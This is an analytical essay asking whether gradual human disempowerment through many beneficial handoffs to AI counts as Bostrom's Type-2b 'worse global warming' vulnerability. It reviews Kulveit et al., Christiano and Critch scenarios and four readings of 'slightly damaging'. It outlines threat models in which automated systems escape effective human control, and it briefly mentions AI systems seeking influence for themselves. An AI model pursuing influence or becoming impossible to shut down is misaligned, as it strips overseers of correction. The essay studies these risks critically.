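# Beneficial delegation to AI and the assumption that each act does slight harm

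## The vulnerable world hypothesis and harm from many small acts

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, raises the possibility that some invention will one day make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless states have by then become far better at preventing dangerous acts and at cooperating with one another. Bostrom sorts the ways this could happen into four types. In one of them, which he calls Type-2b, a great many people each do something slightly damaging for everyday reasons, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe. His example is a much worse version of global warming.

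Some researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) risks describe a similar danger, usually called gradual disempowerment. People, firms and governments hand one function after another to AI systems because they work faster or more cheaply, and humans slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state. As with Type-2b, nobody intends the result and no single decision brings it about. But many of these decisions appear to do good, which complicates the comparison because Type-2b assumes that each act does slight harm.

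Buying software is a small example of such a handoff, a decision to let AI perform a function that people performed before. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) describes a service that Amazon introduced in November 2026. A company can give an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) a budget and rules for which purchases still need a person's approval. Suppose the agent is building a website and needs a sign-in service for the login page. Previously it might have had to wait for someone to approve the purchase. Now it can pick a vendor, start a free trial and pay for a month. Matt Yanchyshyn, the Amazon executive in charge, gave speed as the main reason, saying that companies cannot wait months for a tool while the market changes from week to week. The head of Drata, a firm that automates compliance checks, told Shao that an agent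 cuts the security review of a vendor from weeks of emails and spreadsheets to minutes.

Other firms have gone beyond software subscriptions. According to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone use AI negotiators to make binding deals with suppliers, at a volume no human team could manage.

Suppose that a million firms do the same, and then hand over hiring, pricing and planning as well. Each firm has a good reason at every step. People end up with little say over what the economy produces or for whom, although nobody chose that outcome. Nothing in Amazon's service comes close to this, and an executive at another compliance firm, Vanta, told Shao that deals of seven figures and up will always involve a human. The claim that a million convenient purchases would lead to a loss of human influence needs its own argument. If that claim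 is true, is the result the kind of danger that Bostrom described in 2019?

### The hypothesis and its threshold

Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and many have been shades of gray (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. No one can return a ball to the urn, because people cannot un-invent a technology.

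The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He uses the word "technology" broadly, to include institutional designs and organizational techniques as well as machines. So a way of running a company, such as leaving its purchasing to software, could in principle be a black ball or part of one.

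Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" is roughly the world as it is today, and has three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, particularly when states believe their vital security is at stake. Third, actors have diverse motives. Many care a good deal about money, power, status, comfort and convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls "the apocalyptic residual", would act in ways that destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

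"Semi-anarchic" therefore covers disorder at two levels. No authority above states can make them cooperate, and states have imperfect control over the people they govern. Even well-run states that try hard to prevent murder have some murders.

Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or as a fall of more than 50 per cent in global GDP that lasts for over a decade. As a share of world population, that death toll is more than double that of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. The fall in GDP would be larger than any on record. By the estimate Bostrom cites, the Great Depression cut world output by no more than 15 per cent, and most of the loss was recovered fairly soon. In a 2019 TED talk (transcribed on Amara), Bostrom gave the first threshold as "a billion dead".

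Bostrom could have set the threshold at human extinction, and he mentions a version of the hypothesis that does. The lower threshold suits his purpose, which is to ask whether the default condition is dangerous enough to justify drastic remedies such as mass surveillance or a form of world government. People who dislike those remedies might still accept them to avoid something well short of extinction. The words "at least as bad as" matter for AI because they seem to allow for harms other than deaths and lost output, provided they are as severe. If output kept growing and nobody died, but people no longer had a say in how the world was run, that outcome could meet the threshold only through those words.

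### Four ways to be vulnerable

Bostrom names each type after an imagined case.

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it, as if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): a few powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have strong incentives to do it, as rival nuclear states would if whoever attacked first could escape retaliation.
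- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): ordinary incentives lead a very large number of actors to do slight damage each, and the total is devastating.
- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology carries a hidden risk, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead with it and meet disaster through bad luck, as physicists would if an accelerator experiment unexpectedly turned the planet into an exotic form of matter.

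The paper does touch on AI, and where Bostrom gives it a place among the four types, the place is Type-2a. His main example is a race to build machine superintelligence. A leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. Another example, in a note, concerns rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power. Today that would usually backfire, because it would provoke revolts and wreck the economy. An AI police force, together with robots that could replace human workers, might remove both restraints. (Bostrom thinks the same technology would often weaken the motive too, since a secure and very rich ruler could afford to keep everyone in comfort.)

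That second example partly resembles gradual disempowerment, because the danger comes from rulers no longer needing their people. But in that example, a handful of powerful actors cause the harm by deciding to do something terrible. In the race, too, only a few developers make the decisions that matter. A million firms with purchasing agents are much more like the crowd in Type-2b.

### Worse global warming

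Bostrom builds the Type-2b case by changing some facts about the climate. He notes that typical forecasts without significant action to cut emissions have the average temperature rising by 3 to 4.5°C by 2100. The rise depends on how strongly the climate responds to a given amount of greenhouse gas, and nobody chose the strength of that response. If it had been several times greater, the same emissions might have led to warming of 15 or 20°C.

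Other facts could have been worse as well. Fossil fuels might have been more plentiful and cheaper to extract, and clean energy more expensive and harder to develop. Greenhouse gases might have built up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures rose abruptly. Bostrom adds that for warming to threaten civilization, one may also have to assume that geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, would not work.

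Bostrom himself raises a difficulty with the example. The atmosphere held far more carbon dioxide in the distant past, so if the climate were that sensitive, complex life might never have evolved. He offers a more realistic variant based on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that barely occur in nature. They damage the ozone layer and are also very strong greenhouse gases. If industry had found many more uses for them and their effect on the climate had been large, cumulative and slow to appear, the world could have faced the same danger.

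Unlike in a nuclear first strike, no one in this story has the power to devastate civilization, and each driver or factory owner has an insignificant effect. Bostrom defines a Type-2b vulnerability as a level of technology at which "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action", and their actions together devastate civilization. The definition assumes that the world is still in the semi-anarchic default condition.

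### Why the incentives have to be ordinary

A Type-1 disaster needs very few willing people. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, or over eight thousand people worldwide. If each of them could destroy a city, civilization would not last. But a world in which only one person in a million drove a car would have no climate problem. A Type-2b disaster therefore depends on motives that nearly everyone shares, and Bostrom's examples are money, status and convenience.

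Bostrom imagines a private action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction X of their annual income. The action also has a side effect on others, and if half the world's population takes it, civilization collapses. Few people would take it if X were zero, but more would as X rose. Bostrom suspects that the value needed to tempt half of humanity is below 1 per cent, or less than $300 a year for someone who earns $30,000. He supports this guess by pointing to how little most people give to global charity, though he allows that people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than they would to do good.

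His argument does not depend heavily on the exact number. Suppose people became so much more altruistic that it took a gain of 2 per cent to tempt them instead of 1 per cent. This change would save civilization only if the gain on offer were between 1 and 2 per cent, and many useful technologies offer more. A company that shortens a security review from weeks to minutes has this kind of ordinary incentive, and its managers need no strange beliefs or bad intentions to act on it.

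Fear, like money, can give people an incentive to do harm. Bostrom's other example of Type-2b is a "runaway mob" that kills anyone it meets who refuses to join. Joining is the safe choice for a normal person, and it becomes safer as the mob grows. Competition between firms can follow a milder form of this pattern if firms that keep slow human procedures lose business to firms that have dropped them.

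Bostrom thinks one actor who decides to be more careful would do almost nothing about a Type-2b vulnerability. A rule that binds nearly everyone would help, along with some way to make reluctant states adopt it. Enforcement can be fairly relaxed in the climate case, because emissions take time to build up, governments can penalize polluters afterwards, and it does little harm if a few escape. At the TED talk, the host, Chris Anderson, objected that people would surely have acted if they had seen 10 degrees of warming on the way. "I wouldn't bet on it", Bostrom replied. There is some evidence for both views. Governments phased out CFCs under a treaty, the Montreal Protocol, but by 2019 their efforts to curb greenhouse gases had made little difference globally.

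The million firms fit most of the description. They are numerous, no single firm matters much, and their incentives are ordinary. But the words "slightly damaging" are harder to apply to them. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet a little, whatever good came from burning the fuel. It is much less clear what small damage a company does when it lets software choose a sign-in service.

People often describe delegation to AI as good for others as well as for the firms that delegate. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the research on that subject, argues that humans are selfish, close-minded and incompetent, so handing decisions to aligned AI (AI that reliably does what people intend) "could be a very good outcome", and refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. Bostrom's own wording is also slightly inconsistent about whether each act must do harm. In the talk he spoke of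 "little conveniences" that lead people to do things which "individually have no significant effect", and an act with no significant effect is hard to call even slightly damaging. If a Type-2b disaster has to consist of harmful acts, one that grew out of a million real improvements would seem to fall outside the definition, however bad it was.

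## How gradual disempowerment could follow from useful handoffs to AI

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors have made the fullest argument that many handoffs to AI could end badly even if each one is an improvement. They first published it in January 2025. In *Position*, the version for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit et al. (2025) argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI improves only step by step. Most accounts of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover, but in this one people could lose their influence without any AI system seeking power or betraying its makers, as long as machines become better or cheaper than people at nearly everything institutions need.

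The argument consists of six claims.

1. Economies, states and cultures are fairly well aligned with people today, meaning that they broadly produce what people want. Nothing guarantees that this will last.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and through the systems' reliance on human labor and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on human labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
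4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do, which would make the outcomes worse.
5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the others.
6. If they drift together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps to the point where they cannot keep themselves alive. Kulveit et al. count this as an existential catastrophe.

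All of these claims could be true even if no individual handoff does harm. But they depend heavily on the idea that institutions treat people well partly because they cannot run without them.

### Explicit and implicit control

People exercise explicit control on purpose, when they vote, switch to another brand or go on strike. Implicit control exists because institutions are made of people, and nobody has to exercise it deliberately. A ministry can do only what some official thinks of and other officials are willing to carry out. A company whose staff find an order repugnant will have trouble getting it done, even if nobody organizes a protest. Kulveit et al. think implicit control is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

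The two kinds overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer needs the strikers. Shoppers influence what firms make only while they have money, and most of them get it by working. A retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, but votes have force partly because a government that ignored an election would have to worry that officials, soldiers and taxpayers might refuse to cooperate. So if people lose their human leverage (the influence they have because institutions need their work, taxes, consent or participation), their explicit control is likely to weaken too.

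Delegation can also make an AI system hard to stop using. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways that AI could cause a catastrophe, describes organizations that keep the legal authority to switch a system off but have no workable alternative to it. A hospital might be free to stop using its scheduling software but have no staff left who know how to schedule operations without it. Fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions would make stopping easier, so a hospital that paid for them could delegate scheduling and still reverse that decision later.

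### Firms and workers

In the economy, firms that hand work to AI gain lower costs and faster decisions. Kulveit et al. give several reasons to expect firms to hand over far more than routine tasks, the main one being competition. If AI can choose investments, manage supply chains and react to markets better and faster than managers can, a firm that insists on human approval at every step will lose business to firms that don't. Those rivals may still employ people at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous AI.

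AI is also much easier to scale up than a workforce. Each new accountant takes years to train, but once an AI system is trained, a developer can run as many copies as the available computers can handle.

Gaps in regulation also encourage firms to replace staff with AI. An employer typically pays payroll taxes and has to follow laws on hours, safety and dismissal, while few equivalent rules apply to software. A firm may therefore save money by switching to a system that does the job no better than its staff.

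The last reason is that people invest less in human skills when they expect those skills to lose value. Students see less point in long training, and employers see less point in paying for it. People then become less able to compete, which makes the next handoff more attractive. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) describes a similar process in organizations that save money by replacing labor with AI while using up the human abilities they still depend on. In software, AI output still needs human judgment and maintenance, but firms that cut junior jobs also cut the training that produces experts. A firm that hires no trainee programmers saves their salaries this year, but the resulting shortage of senior programmers may not appear for a decade and will affect every firm that needs them.

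As these handoffs accumulate, workers lose bargaining power, because a threat to quit means little to a firm that can manage without them. If wages then make up a smaller share of income, workers also lose influence as customers, and firms have less reason to make what workers want.

This does not show that humans as a group would lose control of the economy. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that human wages would disappear, but points out that some people would still own capital and could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to those owners. If they did earn wages, competition between easily copied systems might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. On this view, AI would leave economic power with humans but concentrate it among a small number of them.

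Kulveit answered that ownership and taxation both rely on the state. A share certificate has value only while a government enforces it, and people who live on redistributed taxes need the government to keep redistributing them. One of his co-authors added that someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, while a pensioner who loses their pension might. The economic argument is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why the state would stop protecting people.

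### Governments and citizens

Governments need people to pay taxes, run the administration and staff the army and police. Kulveit et al. argue that AI could reduce all three needs.

If firms hand over so much work that AI produces most of the output, the government can collect most of its revenue from a few highly automated companies. It then has less need for a healthy, educated and cooperative workforce, and citizens lose the leverage that comes from paying for the state. Kulveit et al. compare this to rentier states, whose governments get their money from oil or other natural resources and have often been less accountable to their people.

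In administration, agencies make the handoffs and gain speed and lower costs. Citizens may benefit too, for instance by getting a same-day decision on a benefit claim. Part of the leverage at risk belongs to officials, who can object to an order, bend a rule in a hard case or tell a journalist what is going on. Kulveit et al. imagine that politicians might one day turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them, and even to find out what the law is. Elected humans would still formally be in charge. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says that all of this seems good if the AI is well aligned.

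Kulveit objects that someone has to decide whom the AI is aligned with. A republic becomes a dictatorship if government systems serve the president personally, but if they serve the state as an institution, the president may end up approving whatever they propose. There may be a third possibility, in which every citizen has an AI that represents their political interests. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests this as a remedy, but it would have to be a deliberate reform, not a side effect of agencies buying software to clear a backlog.

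*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo's paper on government after AI has matched human abilities, describes a series of steps that could make disempowerment permanent. Human deliberation comes to look like an expensive bottleneck, so it becomes rational to delegate more. People then lose the ability to do the work and can no longer challenge the results. Each step is plausible, but none is certain to follow from the one before. For example, an agency could delegate more but preserve its skills by keeping a small department that practices making decisions without AI.

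A government that hands the work of soldiers and police to AI gains security with fewer casualties and keeps up with its rivals. It also stops depending on people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building. In Bostrom's example of an AI police force, a ruler who wants to kill removes this human restraint deliberately. A democratic government that buys robots to spare its soldiers' lives has a good motive but removes the same restraint, and a later ruler might have a worse motive.

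### Culture

Publishers and studios hand cultural work to AI because they want cheaper material, and individuals do so when they prefer an AI's songs, advice or company. Nearly everyone involved gets something they like, but people lose some of the influence they have from creating ideas and passing them on. Movements that ruined their followers have tended to die out with them, or at least to lose ground to healthier ones. Ideas that AI systems produce and spread would be less constrained in this way.

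*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts this point but notes that people would still be the audience, and that most of them have a strong instinct not to die. An ideology in favor of human extinction might be easy to produce and still attract few people. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what audiences want. His example was anonymous accounts, run from India and Pakistan for small payments, that influence right-wing discussion in the United States, including the thinking of people far richer than those who run the accounts.

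### How the systems affect one another

Suppose voters wanted to protect human jobs by having the state tax automation or require human approval for certain decisions. Firms that had already automated would have a motive to oppose such laws and more money to do it with. They could lobby legislators and pay for campaigns that present the laws as backward. If they succeeded, they would automate further, grow richer, and have more money for the next campaign. A government that depended on their taxes would also have a reason to side with them.

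Kulveit et al. need this link to answer the objection about capital owners. Someone who has lost a job might hope to live on redistributed profits, but the politics of redistribution would be changing at the same time.

One of the paper's authors argued, in a comment on the critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, that feedback between the economy and culture could easily work against human power. The critic replied by asking why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another in fairly good condition if they start out that way and support one another. Rich humans would fund human culture, and human voters would protect human wealth. Feedback can run either way, so interdependence alone does not predict a decline. Something has to start the decline, and for Kulveit et al. that is the growing advantage of machines over people in work that institutions used to need people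 for.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the account of gradual disempowerment contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out the conflict and organized opposition that large technological changes tend to provoke. If he is right, the process may well stall or reverse, although a backlash would have to affect many firms and countries at once to remove the competitive pressure.

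### Handoffs that help and handoffs that are hard to refuse

Kulveit et al. attribute the loss of human influence to machines that are more competitive than people. This implies that handoffs are useful, since a more competitive machine does something better or more cheaply for the firm, agency or person that uses it. To the objection that new technology has usually made people better off, Kulveit et al. reply that growth has so far required human participation, so institutions that pursued growth also had to look after people to some extent. This reply is consistent with the next handoff bringing a similar benefit.

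*Gradual Disempowerment* also describes handoffs that actors can hardly refuse. Decision-makers face pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist are eventually replaced by those who don't. The benefit here is of a different kind, because a firm that automates after its rivals have done so is better off than if it had held out alone, but may be no better off than before anyone automated. The paper also claims that AI will pursue bad incentives more effectively, and this brings in handoffs that harm people from the start. If a company uses AI to make an addictive app more addictive, the harm to each user may be slight, and the case fits Bostrom's description of a Type-2b act quite well. The argument therefore covers several kinds of act, and only some of them raise the puzzle about beneficial delegation.

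Two earlier essays tell similar stories. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a future in which AI pursues goals that are easy to measure at the expense of what people really care about. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to raise someone's wealth on paper than their actual control over resources. Police forces, companies and legislatures would seem to perform better and better. A country that tried to slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. "People really will be getting richer for a while", Christiano wrote, and educated people would have honest disagreements about whether anything had gone wrong. (The essay also has a second part, about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, which Kulveit et al. do not need.)

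Some of the benefits in that story are false. If a police force uses AI to suppress complaints, a fall in complaints is not an improvement. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, imagined a scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) in which the benefits are real for a long time. Companies adopt software that helps managers and then largely replaces them. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, and consumers get many goods at very low prices. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, in ways that regulators cannot follow. Countries with strict rules either relax them or lose significance. By the time people are sure that the companies are not acting in humanity's long-term interest, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Industry eventually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans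 need, and humanity dies out.

In Critch's story, antitrust law judges companies by their effect on consumers, who are getting excellent products for very little money. This makes it difficult or impossible to bring a case against any company. A court that looked for a harmful act would not find one, even though the process as a whole was on its way to killing everyone.

Critch also argued that the outcome hardly depends on who takes which step. In one version, companies automate management before engineering, and in another they automate engineering first, but competition to produce more leads to the same result. He compared this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep walking and that person soon catches up, and it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one person away. Similarly, a single firm that declined to automate would change very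 little.

### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

Rentier states offer some support for the idea that a government will neglect its people once it stops needing them, but they do not show that this is inevitable. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. Most rich countries spend heavily on people who will never work again. Pensioners can vote, and their children would be angry if the state abandoned them, but many people also think that abandoning them would be wrong.

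Being needed also doesn't guarantee good treatment. Stalin's and Mao's governments depended on the labor of peasants, yet their policies starved millions of them. One of the paper's authors has argued that even terrible governments have mostly refrained from starving or killing a large part of their population, and that this restraint lasts only while people are economically indispensable. The famines suggest that being indispensable is weak protection, though it may still be better than none.

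Kulveit also cited the British monarchy as evidence. The tax authority still bears the king's name, but the king has almost no say over what it collects or how the government spends the money. If kings could keep their titles and lose their power, so could presidents, shareholders and voters. Another commenter replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war with Parliament, James II was overthrown, and later British monarchs gave up their remaining power after seeing what happened to Louis XVI in France. The example shows that formal authority can become empty, but the monarchs lost their power to other people, through a long and often violent struggle.

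All of this supports a modest version of the premise, that the need for people's work and cooperation is one of several reasons institutions serve them. If that need disappeared, the remaining reasons might be too weak to protect most people's influence, which makes its loss a serious possibility. This doesn't show that everyone would lose influence, because the owners of AI companies and the heads of governments would have other sources of power. The premise hasn't been tested directly, since no country has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people.

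### Are institutions well aligned today?

Some critics dispute Kulveit et al.'s starting claim that today's institutions are fairly well aligned. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organized interest groups, the majority generally lost. Critics also point to companies that profit from addiction and governments that pursue GDP with little regard for who gets the money. On this view, people have become better off despite their institutions, and AI would continue a decline in human influence that began long ago.

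Kulveit et al. anticipate part of this objection. They claim only that existing systems are aligned to some degree and that AI threatens that alignment, not that these systems are just or fully satisfy human preferences. Supporters of the argument add that corporations and ministries, however badly they treat people, have always had to keep some of them healthy and willing enough to run the institution, and that AI could remove this need.

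That reply seems right, but the objection still weakens the argument somewhat. Americans in the 1980s and 1990s were indispensable as workers and taxpayers, yet they tended to lose when they disagreed with the rich, so being needed may have given them less influence over policy than Kulveit et al. suppose. If so, people have less influence to lose. But institutions that already respond poorly to the public would also be less likely to notice a further loss of influence and correct it.

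## What it means for an act to be slightly damaging

A handoff to AI can benefit the firm that makes it and still be comparable to a Type-2b act, because Type-2b acts always benefit the people who perform them. In Bostrom's example, billions of people take an action because it saves them a fraction of their income, even if that fraction is less than 1 per cent.

That gain can be tiny compared with the loss. Suppose everyone earns $30,000 a year, half of humanity saves 1 per cent of that by taking the action, and the resulting collapse halves all incomes for ten years, which is about the mildest slump that would meet Bostrom's threshold. The collapse costs each person on Earth $150,000, or $300,000 for every person who took the action. Someone who took the action every year for thirty years would have saved $9,000.

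Bostrom calls the action "antisocial" and its side effect a "negative externality", the economists' term for harm that falls on people other than whoever causes it. A note elsewhere in the paper describes the same pattern with risk in place of harm, where someone gains profit or prestige by taking a risk that the whole world shares.

In these examples the actor gains and other people lose. Many of the handoffs to AI in the argument for gradual disempowerment appear to benefit other people too. A firm saves money, its customers pay less, and its staff escape some dull work. Could an act like that still be "slightly damaging"?

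### Four readings of the phrase

Bostrom does not say exactly what he means by "slightly damaging", and his examples fit several meanings. The four meanings below are an interpretation of his text.

- External harm: at least one person other than the actor ends up worse off than if the actor had not acted and everyone else had behaved in the same way.
- Net harm: the act's losses to everyone add up to more than its gains to everyone, including the actor.
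- Contribution: the act adds to a total that would devastate civilization if it grew large enough, and there is a real prospect that it will. The act on its own may leave nobody worse off.
- Risk: the act makes devastation more probable than it would otherwise have been, by however little.

The first two readings both assume that each contributing act does some slight harm (the harm-per-act assumption), but they differ a good deal. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a formal account of how to measure harm, considers a hospital that could kidnap a healthy man named Billy and use his organs to save five patients. The operation would kill one person and save five, but it would clearly harm Billy. The paper's simplest measure of harm to a society adds up the harms to its members, and the benefit to the five patients does not cancel the harm to Billy. An act can therefore do external harm without doing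 net harm.

Exposing someone to a risk is different from harming them, and *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2024), a paper on the harms that forecasts can cause, treats the two separately. In an example that *Quantifying Harm* takes from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, 5 million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying. About five of them can be expected to die, but nearly all the others come to no harm.

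### A car trip

Driving is one of Bostrom's examples. *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* estimates the harm done by a 25-mile Sunday drive in a car that uses a lot of fuel. It starts from the philosopher John Nolt's estimate that the average American's lifetime emissions cause the severe suffering or death of one or two people. If that is right, each kilogram of emissions causes an expected 0.43 person-hours of serious harm. The drive emits 14.1 kilograms, so it causes about six person-hours of expected harm, or one ruined afternoon. The paper also expresses this as a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining somebody's life.

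On these figures the drive does external harm, at least on average. It also adds to the carbon in the atmosphere, so it is a contribution. Whether it satisfies the risk reading depends on the climate. In the real one it may endanger a life without making the devastation of civilization noticeably more likely, but in Bostrom's much more sensitive climate it would add a little to that danger too. (Philosophers disagree about whether one trip does any harm at all, and *It's Not My Fault* (2005) concludes that no defensible moral principle obliges individuals to cut their emissions.)

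Net harm depends on the reason for the trip. A pleasure drive that deprives someone else of an afternoon probably does more harm than good. An ambulance taking a dying patient to hospital does far more good than harm, even if it emits the same 14.1 kilograms. If "slightly damaging" meant net harm, the pleasure drive would be part of a Type-2b problem and the ambulance trip would not, even though both warm the planet equally. That seems an odd way to describe the cause of a climate disaster, even if trips like the ambulance's would never be numerous enough to cause one.

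### An emission in a climate that shows no damage

In Bostrom's variant with delayed warming, greenhouse gases first build up "without much observable or detrimental effect", and then temperatures shoot up. Suppose someone takes the same 25-mile drive early in the first phase.

Nobody suffers at the time of the drive, but some of the gas will still be in the air when temperatures jump, so the drive may do a little harm later. The amount of harm depends on what sets off the jump. *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* quotes a figure of 28.4 billion tonnes for the world's annual carbon dioxide emissions. At that rate, the world emits as much as the drive in about 16 millionths of a second, so if the jump happens when the total reaches a fixed level, the drive brings it forward by about that long. The paper argues that delaying a catastrophe is worthwhile even if nobody can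 prevent it, which suggests that hastening one is a harm. But it is hard to name a person who would be worse off because the disaster came 16 millionths of a second sooner.

It is even less clear whether the drive does net harm, because the driver enjoys it today and the loss to others is remote and tiny.

The contribution reading avoids these difficulties. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses the philosopher Shelly Kagan's distinction between an "underlying dimension", which is what people's acts add to, and the outcome that matters morally. In her main example, taken from Derek Parfit, ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, which will carry it to ten thousand men suffering from thirst in a desert. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, and none of them would feel the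 difference. But it adds to the water in the cart, and if most people add their pints, the men's suffering eases. In the same way, the drive adds to the carbon in the air whether or not it makes anyone worse off.

Nefsky instead asks what reason anyone has to add a pint. She argues that adding to the underlying dimension gives no such reason unless it could also help the men. On the contribution reading, we can identify the acts that make up a disaster without implying that anyone who performed them did wrong.

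The definition above requires a real prospect that the total will grow large enough, because without that limit it would count too many acts as slightly damaging. Another of Nefsky's examples is a walk down a quiet street. If everyone in the city walked down that street at once, people would be crushed in a stampede, so in a sense each walker adds to a total that could kill. But nobody would call an ordinary walk slightly damaging, because there is no real prospect of such a crowd.

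Under the risk test, early emissions are slightly damaging if it is uncertain whether the total will reach the dangerous level, because each one makes that slightly more likely. If the world were certain to go far past that level, one more drive would add to the total without changing the probability of reaching it.

### What Bostrom's wording supports

The best evidence for the harm-per-act assumption is Bostrom's definition, which he sets apart from the surrounding text and which contains the word "damaging". Consistent with this, he also mentions externalities and antisocial acts, and writes that in a Type-2b vulnerability a mass of independent actors are "incentivized to behave destructively".

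In the sentence that leads into the definition, Bostrom instead writes that each actor takes an action that "contributes slightly to what cumulatively becomes a civilization-devastating problem". The devastation comes from the total, and he does not say that each action does damage of its own. Since this sentence introduces Type-2b by name, he presumably meant it to be equivalent to the definition.

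*How vulnerable is the world?*, an essay by Bostrom and van der Merwe based on the 2019 paper, keeps the wording about contribution when it describes this type but omits "damaging". It says that electricity users and drivers have reasons to do things that "contribute very slightly" to the problem. Later, it mentions people who put convenience first when this does "an imperceptible amount of harm to some important global good". This wording still counts the act as harmful, but the harm is to a shared good, such as a stable climate, and no particular person has to be worse off.

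The two-phase climate also counts against a strict reading. Bostrom presents it as one way that warming could have been a worse problem, in the passage that illustrates Type-2b, so he evidently did not think that each act must do visible damage at the time. A defender of the external-harm reading can reply that "without much" effect allows for a little, and that an emission in the first phase may hurt someone in the second. The same reply works for Bostrom's variant in which chlorofluorocarbons have "delayed cumulative effects". So these variants show that the damage can come late, which is compatible with every act doing some damage.

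The other two readings have less support. Neither text compares what a driver gains from one trip with what everyone else loses, as a test of net harm would require. Bostrom accepts that harm can take the form of risk, but his clearest example belongs to Type-2a. In that example, Manhattan Project scientists calculate a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion will ignite the atmosphere, and may decide to go ahead because they fear Germany will get the bomb first.

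The risk reading would also include some cases that look unlike global warming. If a million laboratories each ran an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of releasing a pathogen that ends civilization, the chance that at least one would release it would be about 63 per cent. Each experiment would be only slightly dangerous, but any one of them could cause the disaster alone. Type-2b requires devastation to be the combined effect of many actions, so raising the risk is probably not enough by itself.

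The contribution reading fits the most passages, but it has to treat "slightly damaging" as shorthand for "adding slightly to the damage". That is a natural way to talk about emissions, though it doesn't quite match the definition. A reader who puts the formal definition first could reasonably insist that every act must do some external harm.

### A firm's first handoff

Neither text applies Type-2b to beneficial delegation, so readers have to infer whether it belongs there. For example, a firm that has never used AI might let an AI agent choose and pay for a sign-in service, and the service might work well.

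After the handoff, a vendor may lose a sale that a human buyer would have given it, and an employee who used to approve purchases may get fewer hours. But nearly every business decision has losers of this kind. A new bakery takes customers from the old one, and nobody considers that a small step towards the devastation of civilization. A harm is relevant here only if harms of its kind could build up into the disaster. The obvious candidate is a slight loss of human leverage, but whether that loss is itself a harm is disputable. If it isn't, and the firm moves the employee to better work and no vendor loses business, the handoff does no external harm.

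Net harm is even harder to find. The firm gets its website sooner, and customers may pay a little less. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors on gradual disempowerment, told Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, that the short run "probably looks really good for the average human". Someone could try to show that each handoff does net harm by assigning it a share of the eventual catastrophe, but that requires a sound way to divide a collective loss among the acts that led to it.

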